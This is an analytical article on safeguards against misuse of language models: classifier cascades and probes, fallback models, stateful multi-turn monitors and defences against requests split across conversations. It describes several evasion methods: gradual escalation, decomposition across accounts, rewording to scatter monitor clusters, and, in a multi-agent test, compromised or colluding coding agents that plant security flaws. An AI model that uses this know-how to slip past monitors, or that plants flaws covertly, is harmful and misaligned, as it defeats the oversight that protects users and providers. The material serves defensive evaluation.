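The vulnerability counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The exchange classifier was also larger than the old output classifier, which may explain some of the improvement. The experiment alone is therefore weak evidence for how much the pairing helps, though the argument from the HR example doesn't depend on it.

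### A cheap check that decides when to run a costly one

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers. To reduce this, the team added a first classifier that uses less compute. It checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a step that needed little compute quickly rejected most candidates.

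Aleph Alpha's guard also runs its fast checks first, but a match there can block the message. In Anthropic's design, the first classifier, which needs less compute, never blocks anything. A false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing time, so the threshold can be low. It also needs to be low, because the second classifier never receives the harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the whole system catches about 93%.

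The first classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it. Any further saving therefore had to come mostly from making the first classifier cheaper.

The final system uses a linear probe for this. As a language model writes, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

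A single odd token could push the score up, so the system uses a running average over recent tokens. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe nearly matched the larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

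| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

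Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, while at the old rate there would have been about 19. The difference is harder to explain by luck, although the team also changed the rewards and half of the target questions. No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the two staged systems, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

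The final system's saving in computation is much clearer than its reduction in refusals. Anthropic's summary reports that the system adds about 1% to computation and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, down 87% from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the 0.38% came from a different constitution and a different sample. When the team rebuilt the older design and measured it on production traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

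Most guard APIs could copy only part of Anthropic's approach. A guard that receives text through an API can check the answer together with its question, and can first run a classifier that uses little compute, but it has no access to the model's activations. A probe needs those activations, so only a company that runs the model can use one. This includes customers who run an open model on their own servers.

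### How much of the conversation the classifier reads

The published system appears to read the full transcript, not just the latest exchange. Cunningham and colleagues write that it judges each part of an answer in its "full conversational context". The 2025 input classifier, the type that became the exchange classifier, also has instructions to check whether any turn from the user or the assistant is harmful. The probe depends on earlier turns too, because the model computes each new token's activations from the whole conversation so far.

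The older input classifier therefore read questions and answers together, but one turn late. It would have received the question about the pregnancy together with "Yes, since March" only when the manager sent his next message, after he already had the answer.

Anthropic's deployed classifiers appear to reread old turns as well. Its developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to delete or edit a refused turn before continuing, because otherwise the refusals will continue. A blocked question left in the history can cause the same problem with Bedrock Guardrails.

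A classifier that reads the context as well as the answer has much more text to process. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic from the 2025 study, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so an answer with its context is about 33 times as long as the answer alone. Anthropic keeps the computation manageable by caching, so the classifier doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new part of the answer.

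It is less clear how well the system works in long conversations. The team cut off the recorded attacks in its test at 20,000 tokens and didn't report results separately for short and long conversations. Neither study describes a record that carries over between conversations, so both generations are stateless.

### Rare harm and small error rates

Whether a classifier's alarms are useful depends largely on whether its refusal rate is 0.05% or 1%. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones.

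| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 900 | About 500 | 64% |

At 1%, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Better recall would barely change this, because even a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful requests would have only 9% precision.

Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged, including harmful ones, so it is not quite a false positive rate. Anthropic measured it over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It amounts to 500 flags per million requests. If 1,000 requests in a million had concerned these weapons, catching 90% of them would have taken 900 flags. So either fewer than 1,000 did, or recall on real traffic was well below 90%.

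The first explanation seems more likely, as few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents. If 100 requests in a million were harmful and the system caught 90 of them, 410 of its 500 flags would be false, and precision would be 18%. Anthropic could still reasonably accept this, because the false alarms would affect only 0.04% of harmless requests, and a single missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. A company that wants to keep its chatbot from discussing a competitor might not find a system with the same precision worth using.

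False positives also add up over a conversation. If a guard checks every turn with a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations. At a 0.05% rate, it interrupts about 2.5%. In practice, if a classifier rereads the transcript, its errors will be less independent because it judges the same earlier passages again at every turn.

### What happens to a flagged request

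Anthropic now uses classifiers on many of its models, and *Refusals and fallback* lists them as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5, Opus 5.5 and 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When a classifier declines a request, the application gets a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and the policy area. In a sample from AWS, which also offers Claude models, the area is "cyber" and the answer is empty. Because the refusal doesn't arrive as an error, a program that checks only for errors would treat it as a successful answer.

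The application can then send the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic's own products do this automatically when a classifier flags a biology question sent to Fable 5, and Opus 5 answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Opus 5 knows less about biology and would be less useful to someone developing a weapon. A person with a harmless question still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one.

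A false alarm does less harm when another model answers instead, so the provider can tolerate more of them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. It then rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, it reported that this had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected recall, except to say that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content.

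Anthropic's system cards, its reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, describe similar arrangements in other fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* mentions a safeguard for frontier language model development that also hands requests to an Opus model. How strict the safeguards are depends on what a model can do. Sonnet 5 is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it cyber safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that the cyber safeguards for Opus 5 use a probe on all traffic and a language-model classifier on flagged conversations, which would be the same basic design Anthropic published for weapons.

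A refusal stops one request, but the attacker can reword it and try again. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A monitor that examines batches of requests would probably have a better chance of noticing such a search for jailbreaks than a classifier that judges each interaction separately. Attackers trigger many refusals as they search. Cunningham and colleagues counted attack attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, at least 100 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

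## Experiments on risk that builds up within one conversation

A user can work up to a harmful request gradually, starting with a harmless question, building on the model's answers, and ending with something the model would have refused at the outset. Each message may look acceptable by itself, so a guard that judges messages one at a time can pass them all. Researchers have therefore built monitors that keep a record of the conversation. Three studies from 2026 tested such monitors, with conflicting results on how much the record helps.

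### A monitor with a running score

Suppose a detector scores four messages in a row at 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. A guard that blocks any message above 0.5 passes all four. A simple stateful monitor could instead keep a running score *s* and update it after every message:

*s* = 0.8 × previous *s* + new score

It stops the conversation when *s* passes 1.0. The table compares the attack with a harmless conversation in which every message scores 0.25.

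| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running score, attack | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.87 | **1.15** | | | | |
| Running score, harmless | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 | **1.04** |

The monitor stops the attack at the fourth turn, but it also stops the harmless conversation at the eighth. A long chat about chemistry homework might resemble that harmless conversation, seeming slightly suspicious throughout but never being harmful.

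If every message scores *x*, the running score approaches 5*x*. A limit of 1.0 eventually stops any conversation whose messages all score above 0.20, which is much stricter than the original limit of 0.5. The operator could raise the limit to 1.25, which the harmless conversation never reaches. The model would then answer the attack's fourth message. If the fifth also scored 0.45, the running score would reach 1.37 and the monitor would stop the attack, one message later than before.

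This monitor is stateful because it stores *s* between calls, but a stateless guard could reach the same verdicts if the application sent it the whole transcript. The guard would score every message again and recalculate *s* from the beginning. Storing *s* avoids the work and cost of checking old messages again.

### DeepContext: learning what to remember

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a monitor that learns what to carry forward. A BERT-type model converts each message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, with more weight on words that matter for safety. A recurrent network, which is a network that passes a stored state from one step to the next, then combines this list with a state of 2,048 numbers:

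new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × candidate

The network calculates the candidate, a proposed new state, from the current message and the old state. The value *z*, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state the candidate replaces. The network calculates a separate *z* for each of the state's 2,048 numbers at every turn, whereas the simple monitor always keeps 80% of its one number.

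A final classifier receives both the state and the numbers for the current message. This lets it catch a single blatant request in an otherwise harmless conversation, which it might miss if it received only the state.

The team trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They tested it on 210 attacks spread over several turns and 800 harmless conversations. The attacks came from six collections, some written by people and some generated automatically. The harmless conversations included general chat, instructions and requests to call software functions.

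| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 0.84 | 3.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 60% | 76% | 0.67 | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 57% | 83% | 0.67 | 3.1% |
| Google Model Armor | 54% | 63% | 0.58 | 8.3% |
| AWS prompt-attack filter | 40% | 36% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% | 0.19 | 1.8% |

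The last column is calculated from the recall, the precision and the size of the test set. DeepContext caught many more attacks than Granite Guardian at a similar false positive rate, so a looser threshold doesn't explain the difference.

The AWS filter's F1 was only slightly higher than the 0.34 that a detector would get by flagging every conversation in this test. Azure's F1 was lower because it flagged hardly any conversations.

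If only 1% of conversations were attacks, DeepContext's precision would fall from 86% to about 19%.

The team also tested whether language models do better with more history by giving four models either the full conversation or a sliding window of the last five turns.

| Model | F1 with full conversation | F1 with last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
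| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of them did better with the full conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack. That is plausible for small models, but a larger model may handle long text better. The test also limited how much the extra history could help, because half of the harmless conversations had four turns or fewer, which made the two inputs identical.

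A sliding window can miss the message that reveals the user's purpose. For example, a five-turn window no longer contains a message from six turns ago.

### Problems with the DeepContext comparison

All four authors have Highflame email addresses, and they describe DeepContext as the basis of "our broader security pipeline", so they have a commercial interest in showing that stateless guards fall short. The results may still be right, but the test favours their system in several ways.

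DeepContext's training data included other conversations from three of the ten collections used in the test. These three supplied 270 of the 1,010 test conversations. The team kept the test conversations out of the training data, but DeepContext had still learned from similar material, whereas the other detectors were off-the-shelf.

The DeepContext paper also doesn't report results on the multi-turn test with the guard's state reset after every message, so it is unclear how much of the guard's lead comes from memory and how much from training. Its F1 of 0.98 on single messages suggests that training accounts for at least some of the lead.

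The results for the cloud services are even harder to interpret because the team doesn't describe how it sent the conversation to each one. If it followed Google's advice and sent Model Armor only the newest message, Model Armor had less information than DeepContext. If it joined the messages into one text, it went against that advice. A company can't tell from the score whether Model Armor would miss the same attacks in its own setup.

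In the single-message test, which the team describes as harmful requests mixed with harmless ones on similar themes, the AWS filter caught 4% of the harmful examples, Azure caught none, and Model Armor caught 96%. AWS and Azure may have scored so low only because the team tested their prompt-attack filters on a task they weren't designed for. A plain request for something dangerous may contain no prompt attack, and the team doesn't mention testing AWS's harmful-content filter.

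The same mismatch could have lowered the AWS and Azure scores on the multi-turn attacks, because the user in a gradual attack may never tell the model to ignore its rules.

The reported timings are also inconsistent. The results table gives Granite Guardian's average latency as 125 milliseconds per turn, which would be quick enough for most chatbots. But in the discussion, the team gives 1,430 milliseconds and calls the model unusable for real-time chat, without explaining the difference. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds, so it was either about 7 or about 75 times as fast.

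One of the sample conversations shows how a monitor with memory can block a question that is harmless on its own. A user asked a chatbot what it had learned about Donald Trump, and it replied that it couldn't change its knowledge without an authorised party. The user asked who that was, and then "Who do you think I am?" DeepContext blocked this last question, with a risk score of 0.54. In the next message, the user claimed to be an administrator, apparently to deceive the chatbot, but a merely curious user could have asked the same question.

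### Conversational Risk Accumulation: eight turns on each side

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) use the term "conversational risk accumulation" for harm that arises from a combination of turns that are each acceptable alone. Their monitor tracks this risk with three signals. They also sent the ordinary guards the full transcript to give them a better chance of detecting it.

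The drift signal measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening. An embedding model converts the opening and a summary of the current conversation into two vectors, and the signal is one minus their cosine similarity. It is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the subject changes.

The accumulation signal tracks what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. More sensitive details count for more, and the risk grows faster than the number of details. For a person, the monitor might track name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. It squares the share of these that the model has disclosed, so one detail out of six gives 1/36, or about 0.03, three give 0.25, and all six give 1. This could catch someone who collects a colleague's address and daily routine one question at a time.

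The compliance signal tracks the model's refusals over the last few turns. It rises if the model refused at first but now mostly complies, because the user may be gradually overcoming its refusals.

To test these signals, the team generated 1,200 conversations, half risky and half harmless, on matching topics. Each had eight user turns, so a detector couldn't use the number of turns to tell them apart. In the risky conversations, the user assembled a forbidden procedure from fragments, pressed the model to become more compliant, or collected details about a target.

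A weighted sum of the three signals had an AUC of 0.598, not much better than guessing. At the threshold meant to catch 90% of risky conversations, it flagged two thirds of the harmless ones.

It did worst on conversations that collected details about a target, with an AUC of 0.159. The harmless versions were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the risky ones used invented people. The name-detection software found more names in the harmless conversations, so the accumulation signal was higher for those than for the risky ones.

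The team therefore trained a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals with other features, such as the length of each answer. Its AUC was 0.993. But the generator had built the conversations from a limited set of templates, and when GPT-4o-mini reworded them, the AUC fell to 0.829, apparently because CRA-Net had learned some of the original wording. The team also trained a variant to ignore which kind of attack it was processing, and its AUC was 0.919 on both the original and the reworded conversations.

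Neither network detected unfamiliar kinds of attack well. The team expanded the set to five kinds, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The average AUC was 0.628 for the original network and 0.647 for the variant. When the kind left out of training was assembling a procedure from fragments, both scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank harmless conversations as riskier than attacks.

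Existing guards did far better on the five-kind set, without any training on it. Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard received the full transcripts and had AUCs of 0.996 and 0.992. Neither stored anything between calls, so a stateless guard could screen these conversations accurately if it received enough text.

These near-perfect scores may exaggerate how well the guards follow a conversation. Some of the templates include an openly harmful request. In one kind of attack, for example, the user has the model adopt an unrestricted character, then asks that character for harmful content. A guard might catch that request without seeing the earlier turns. Mishra and colleagues don't report how the same guards scored on single messages, so the result doesn't show that the history helped.

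### Results on human-written conversations

The team then tested the detectors on 750 attacks, which it describes as human-written, and 222 harmless chats. The attacks come from CoSafe, a collection in which later messages refer back to earlier ones (for example, "And its population?"). All conversations had three user turns.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 |
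| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 scored almost the same on the synthetic conversations, where both received the full transcript. They also received the same history here, so the gap between them must come from the models themselves. A buyer who had compared them only on synthetic attacks would have had no reason to expect this gap.

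CRA-Net did better than Llama Guard 3 although it had trained only on synthetic conversations. At the threshold the team had set in advance, it flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats but caught only 20.7% of the attacks, a weakness its AUC doesn't show. A company could lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but it would need its own labelled conversations to choose the new value.

Qwen3Guard's AUC of 0.997 also needs checking. In the same table, the threshold that catches 90% of attacks also flags 100% of harmless chats. That would make the AUC at most about 0.95, so the two figures can't both be right. The false positive figure may come from an error in setting the threshold, but the team doesn't explain it.

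The attacks and the harmless chats also came from different sources. The harmless chats came from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and the team removed any that contained unsafe keywords. Differences in style or subject may have made the two groups easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless conversations on the same topic.

### When the number of turns gives the answer away

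Mishra and colleagues matched the lengths because of a flaw they describe in an existing version of the CoSafe data. That version contains 1,800 conversations: 750 gradual attacks with three user turns each, and 1,050 comparison cases with one user turn each. A program that only counts turns can therefore separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0.

The weighted sum of the three signals scored 0.9999 on this set, but the score is misleading because every comparison case is a conversation with only one turn. A one-turn conversation can't drift from its opening, so the drift signal is close to zero for all of these cases.

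When the team compared the same attacks with harmless three-turn chats, the AUC of the weighted sum fell to 0.083, meaning that the sum almost always ranked the harmless chats as riskier. Harmless users often change the subject, which attackers working toward a goal tend not to do.

The comparison cases also represented ordinary traffic poorly, because many of them were direct attacks. When the team applied the threshold from this set to 120 harmless conversations, the weighted sum flagged all of them. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect score on the synthetic conversations but reached only 0.659 on the flawed set, probably because it rated many of the direct attacks as harmful too.

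DeepContext's test has a milder form of this problem. Its attacks had a median of seven turns and a maximum of 49, while the harmless conversations had a median of four and a maximum of 18. Any conversation with more than 18 turns was therefore an attack. A recurrent network can learn to count turns, and Albrethsen and colleagues don't report how accurately conversation length alone would have identified the attacks. Longer conversations also give every detector more chances to raise an alarm.

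Removing the turn count from a network's inputs isn't enough to prevent this, because the state changes with every turn and can still encode the count. In training CRA-Net, Mishra's team added a second network to predict the conversation's length from the state, and penalised CRA-Net whenever the second network succeeded.

### ORBIT: one judge, with and without history

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, though with agents instead of chats. It is a framework for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems. Two of its defences use the same judge model, GPT-5 Nano, with the same criteria. One judges each message or tool call by itself, while the other also receives everything the agent has produced so far. Any difference in their results should therefore come from the history.

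In the main coding test, several GPT-5.4 agents fix bugs in the same software project. In some runs, one agent also has secret instructions to insert a security flaw. In others, two agents each make a change that is harmless alone but creates a flaw when combined with the other's. For example, one agent moves the file-opening code into a new function but leaves out its safety check, and the other calls that function without adding the check.

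| Attack | No defence | Judge without history | Judge with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| Two colluding agents | 30% | 30% | 34% |

The figures are attack success rates. Each comes from 50 runs, so 30% and 34% differ by only two runs. History made no measurable difference to either attack.

The two judges also had similar results at stricter thresholds for blocking. When blocking required 90% certainty, the compromised agent succeeded in 30% of runs without history and 32% with it. In harmless runs at the normal threshold, the judge wrongly blocked 27 actions without history and 31 with it. The history-aware judge therefore gave no extra protection here and raised slightly more false alarms, although differences this small could be due to chance.

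When a single agent is compromised, the flaw often appears in one tool call, such as an edit that passes a user's text straight to the operating system. The judge can detect it without the earlier context.

A longer history doesn't show the judge the whole flaw when colluding agents split it between them, because the judge keeps a separate history for each agent. When it checks the second agent's call to the unsafe function, it has that agent's earlier work but not the first agent's change, which would make the danger visible. A joint history of both agents might do better, but Hagag and colleagues didn't test one.

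The judge may also not have been told what to look for. The published criteria for specific attacks cover injected instructions and compromised agents, but not collusion. GPT-5 Nano may also be too weak to use a long history well, since it was one of the models that did worse with the full conversation in the DeepContext test.

The attacks used fixed instructions that didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew that the judge read one action at a time could try to spread the damage over more steps, and history might then help more than it did here.

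### Storage, model quality or more history

The findings conflict most clearly over Qwen3Guard. In the DeepContext test, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 36% of attacks. In the test by Mishra and colleagues, the 0.6-billion-parameter version ranked nearly all attacks above the harmless chats. The smaller model is unlikely to be that much better, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests.

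The DeepContext attacks were longer and came from more varied sources. The studies also used different measures. A model can have a high AUC and low recall, as CRA-Net did (0.919 and 20.7%), so Qwen3Guard could have ranked the DeepContext conversations well but used a threshold that was too strict for them.

Storing state between requests can't explain the differences in accuracy, because DeepContext calculates its state only from the messages so far. A stateless service with the same network could rebuild that state from the transcript and return the same verdict.

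CRA-Net's published software recalculates its signals from the whole conversation at every turn. This took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1,743 milliseconds per turn in a 128-turn one. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read an eight-turn transcript, so at that length CRA-Net was only slightly faster than a guard that rereads the whole conversation each time.

Stored state helps when the guard doesn't receive the full transcript, for example because the model provider stores the conversation or the application drops old turns to save space. A stateful monitor can then update its record as each message arrives, provided it received the earlier messages and has an identifier that links each message to its conversation.

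How much history a detector needs is less clear. In CoSafe, the attacks refer back to earlier messages, so a guard that receives only the last message should often fail. But Llama Guard 3 did poorly even with all three turns, so a guard must also be able to use the history it receives. In ORBIT, the extra history didn't contain the missing information. In the DeepContext test, the team compared five turns with the full conversation but didn't report how the language models did with only one turn.

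To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run one detector on the same conversations three times, giving it only the newest message, then the last five turns, then the full transcript. They would need harmful and harmless conversations of equal length on similar topics, and would compare recall at the same false positive rate. Repeating the test with a stronger model would show whether that model gains more from the history.

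A company that tests its own filters on full transcripts can include a stronger model in the comparison. The company should send more history if recall rises with the amount of text, but change the detector first if recall rises only with the stronger model.

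## Harmful tasks split across separate conversations

A full transcript helps a guard only if the related messages belong to the same conversation. When a user opens a new chat, the application starts an empty transcript, so the next payload contains nothing from the previous chat. If the contractor with the payroll questions opens a new chat each day, the guard receives four transcripts with one question each. On Wednesday it receives only the question about a colleague's holiday, which could just as well come from someone planning a meeting.

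Request splitting, which researchers usually call a decomposition attack, spreads one harmful task over several requests that each look harmless. It doesn't always take technical skill. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write cover letters and interview answers. A guard that blocked requests for cover letters would also block honest applicants.

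A stateful monitor can link such requests by account or by content, and researchers have tested both.

### How little a single request gives away

Brown and colleagues built a set of test questions called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They needed questions that a well-guarded model refuses, since nobody has to split a question that the model would answer anyway. The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, an existing multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, into more harmful ones. It kept only the questions that passed three filters:

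- Several strong models that were willing to answer all chose the same option, which the team took as a sign that the answer was correct.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused the question.
- Weaker models without safeguards got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

Fifty biology questions passed the filters, and the team made another 15 on cybersecurity. The paper gives 4,800 as the number of biology candidates in one place, but the rounds listed in its appendix add up to 7,500. By either count, the filters removed about 99% of them.

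When the team asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly, it answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused most of them. Splitting the questions raised this to 45–51%, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak tested. But the benefit depends on what the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, got 73% right both with and without GPT-5's help.

To test detection, the team split up both the refused questions and ordinary WMDP questions, which models almost always answer. The detector had to distinguish pieces of refused questions from pieces of ordinary ones. Both sets cover similar subjects, so it couldn't succeed by flagging everything about biology. The team also tested the detector on jailbreak prompts made from the same questions.

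| Llama-Guard-3-8B | AUC on split requests | AUC on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on the same kinds of attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Jailbreak prompts are easier to detect than split requests, probably because they contain the harmful question and often unusual wording meant to get it answered. A split request may contain neither. Even after training, the detector ranked split requests only slightly better than the untrained version ranked jailbreaks.

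The detector also had an advantage that a real guard wouldn't have, because it was trained on a fifth of the test material, which the same model had generated. An operator who doesn't know in advance how an attacker will split a task should expect this detector to score below 0.76.

### Remembering each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then tested a stateful monitor that keeps a small buffer of requests for every user. It works in four steps:

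1. The trained Llama Guard scores each request by itself.
2. The monitor saves up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, from all of the user's conversations.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved requests, from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that the user is harmful, the monitor refuses all further requests from that user.

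The first step is stateless, so a company could use its guard API to do it. But the company would have to save the text and scores of requests the guard let through, and many logs contain only the requests it flagged.

The team simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard was the judge in step 3, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger Llama 3 70B was. The larger gain with Llama 3 70B fits the idea that stronger models make better use of history than the mostly small ones in the DeepContext test.

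A simpler monitor could save each user's last 30 requests, but harmless requests would soon push out the relevant ones. If a user sends 400 requests and four of them, spread evenly, belong to a harmful task, the last 30 contain 0.3 of those four on average. The buffer can keep all four, however old, if they score high enough.

The buffer may not keep the harmful requests. An AUC of 0.76 means that a harmless request outscores a harmful one 24% of the time. About 95 of the 396 harmless requests would therefore outscore the average harmful one. The buffer has only 30 places, so it would keep a harmful request only if that request looked unusually suspicious. Everyday questions about recipes or spreadsheets would probably score lower than the harmless biology questions in this test, so the buffer might do better on ordinary traffic.

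Brown and colleagues acknowledge that many harmless requests still weaken the buffer. At 90% recall, the buffer's precision was between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flagged users were harmless. The real false positive rate is unknown because the column labeled "false positive rate" contains one minus the precision.

The buffer's precision hardly changed when the harmful share of a user's requests fell from one in ten to one in 4,000. At the lowest rate, a user with 400 requests would usually have no harmful ones, so the steady precision may mostly reflect how many of the simulated users were harmful rather than a strength of the buffer.

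A false alarm also does more damage here than with an ordinary guard, because the user loses access to the service instead of one answer. With precision this low, a provider would do better to have a person review flagged users before blocking them.

### Linking requests by content

A per-user buffer fails if an attacker uses several accounts, because each buffer then holds only part of the task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that links requests by their content. The monitor screens coding agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions.

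For each request, an ordinary monitor first reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An embedding model then converts the conversation into a vector *e*. The system has already grouped earlier conversations from all users into clusters, each with a centre *c*, and it looks for the closest one:

closest cluster = the cluster with the largest *e* · *c*

If a conversation is too different from the closest cluster, the system starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it adds the conversation to the closest cluster and adjusts that cluster's centre. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and sorted by score.

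A language model reviews the evidence if the current request is suspicious by itself or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5 for the top four scores, and four accounts each send a related request that scores 0.4. An ordinary monitor wouldn't flag any of them, but their scores total 1.6. The language model then reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones, and allows or refuses it.

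A user's request can therefore fail because of what other users have asked. If many honest new employees asked an HR chatbot about payroll, their questions would be in the same cluster as the contractor's. The language model would have to distinguish their questions from steps in a plan.

The system compares each new request only with the cluster centres, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would be too slow for live traffic. It sends few requests to the language model for review, and about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor. The rest can take noticeably longer. Storage grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

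### How well the clustering monitor worked

The team built an attack that split hacking exercises across separate agent sessions so that no session contained the whole task. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation but only 20% of the split attacks.

In the main test, the team hid 50 such attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web tasks, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini with the same instructions. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

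| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At equal recall in the larger test, clustering cut false alarms by about half. But a false alarm rate of 4.30% across 27,200 harmless conversations means about 1,170 wrongful refusals, in a test with only 272 harmful conversations. Even at the lower rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them.

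The monitor would probably refuse honest security testers more often than the average user, because their work most resembles the attacks. The test policy forbade exploit exercises from hacking competitions, but the team doesn't recommend that rule outside the experiment. Nearly all the harmless traffic came from other kinds of work, so the results don't show how often the monitor would refuse a professional tester.

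The definition of a caught attack is generous too, because one refusal doesn't stop an attacker who can reword the request or continue from another account. This definition may also explain why the ordinary monitor caught at least 55% here but only 20% in the earlier comparison, though the team doesn't discuss the difference.

Brown and colleagues also claim that clustering detects attacks about 30% earlier. In the larger test, the detection time they report fell from 37.2 to 25.4 harmful steps. They label this figure "99", which normally means the 99th percentile, but the monitors missed 32% and 15% of attacks at these settings. The study uses the full length of a missed attack as its detection time, so the 99th percentile may well be a missed attack. The drop would then show little about how quickly the monitor catches the attacks it does detect.

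### Attackers who knew how the monitor worked

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the clustering monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. Varying the wording could scatter one attack over several clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The team changed the design to compare each request with several related clusters and show the language model only the most suspicious evidence.

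These changes don't help if the parts of a task have little in common. Questions about payroll staff and bank details might fall into related clusters, but a question about someone's holiday probably wouldn't. A per-user buffer could connect the holiday question to the others if it scored high enough to stay in the buffer.

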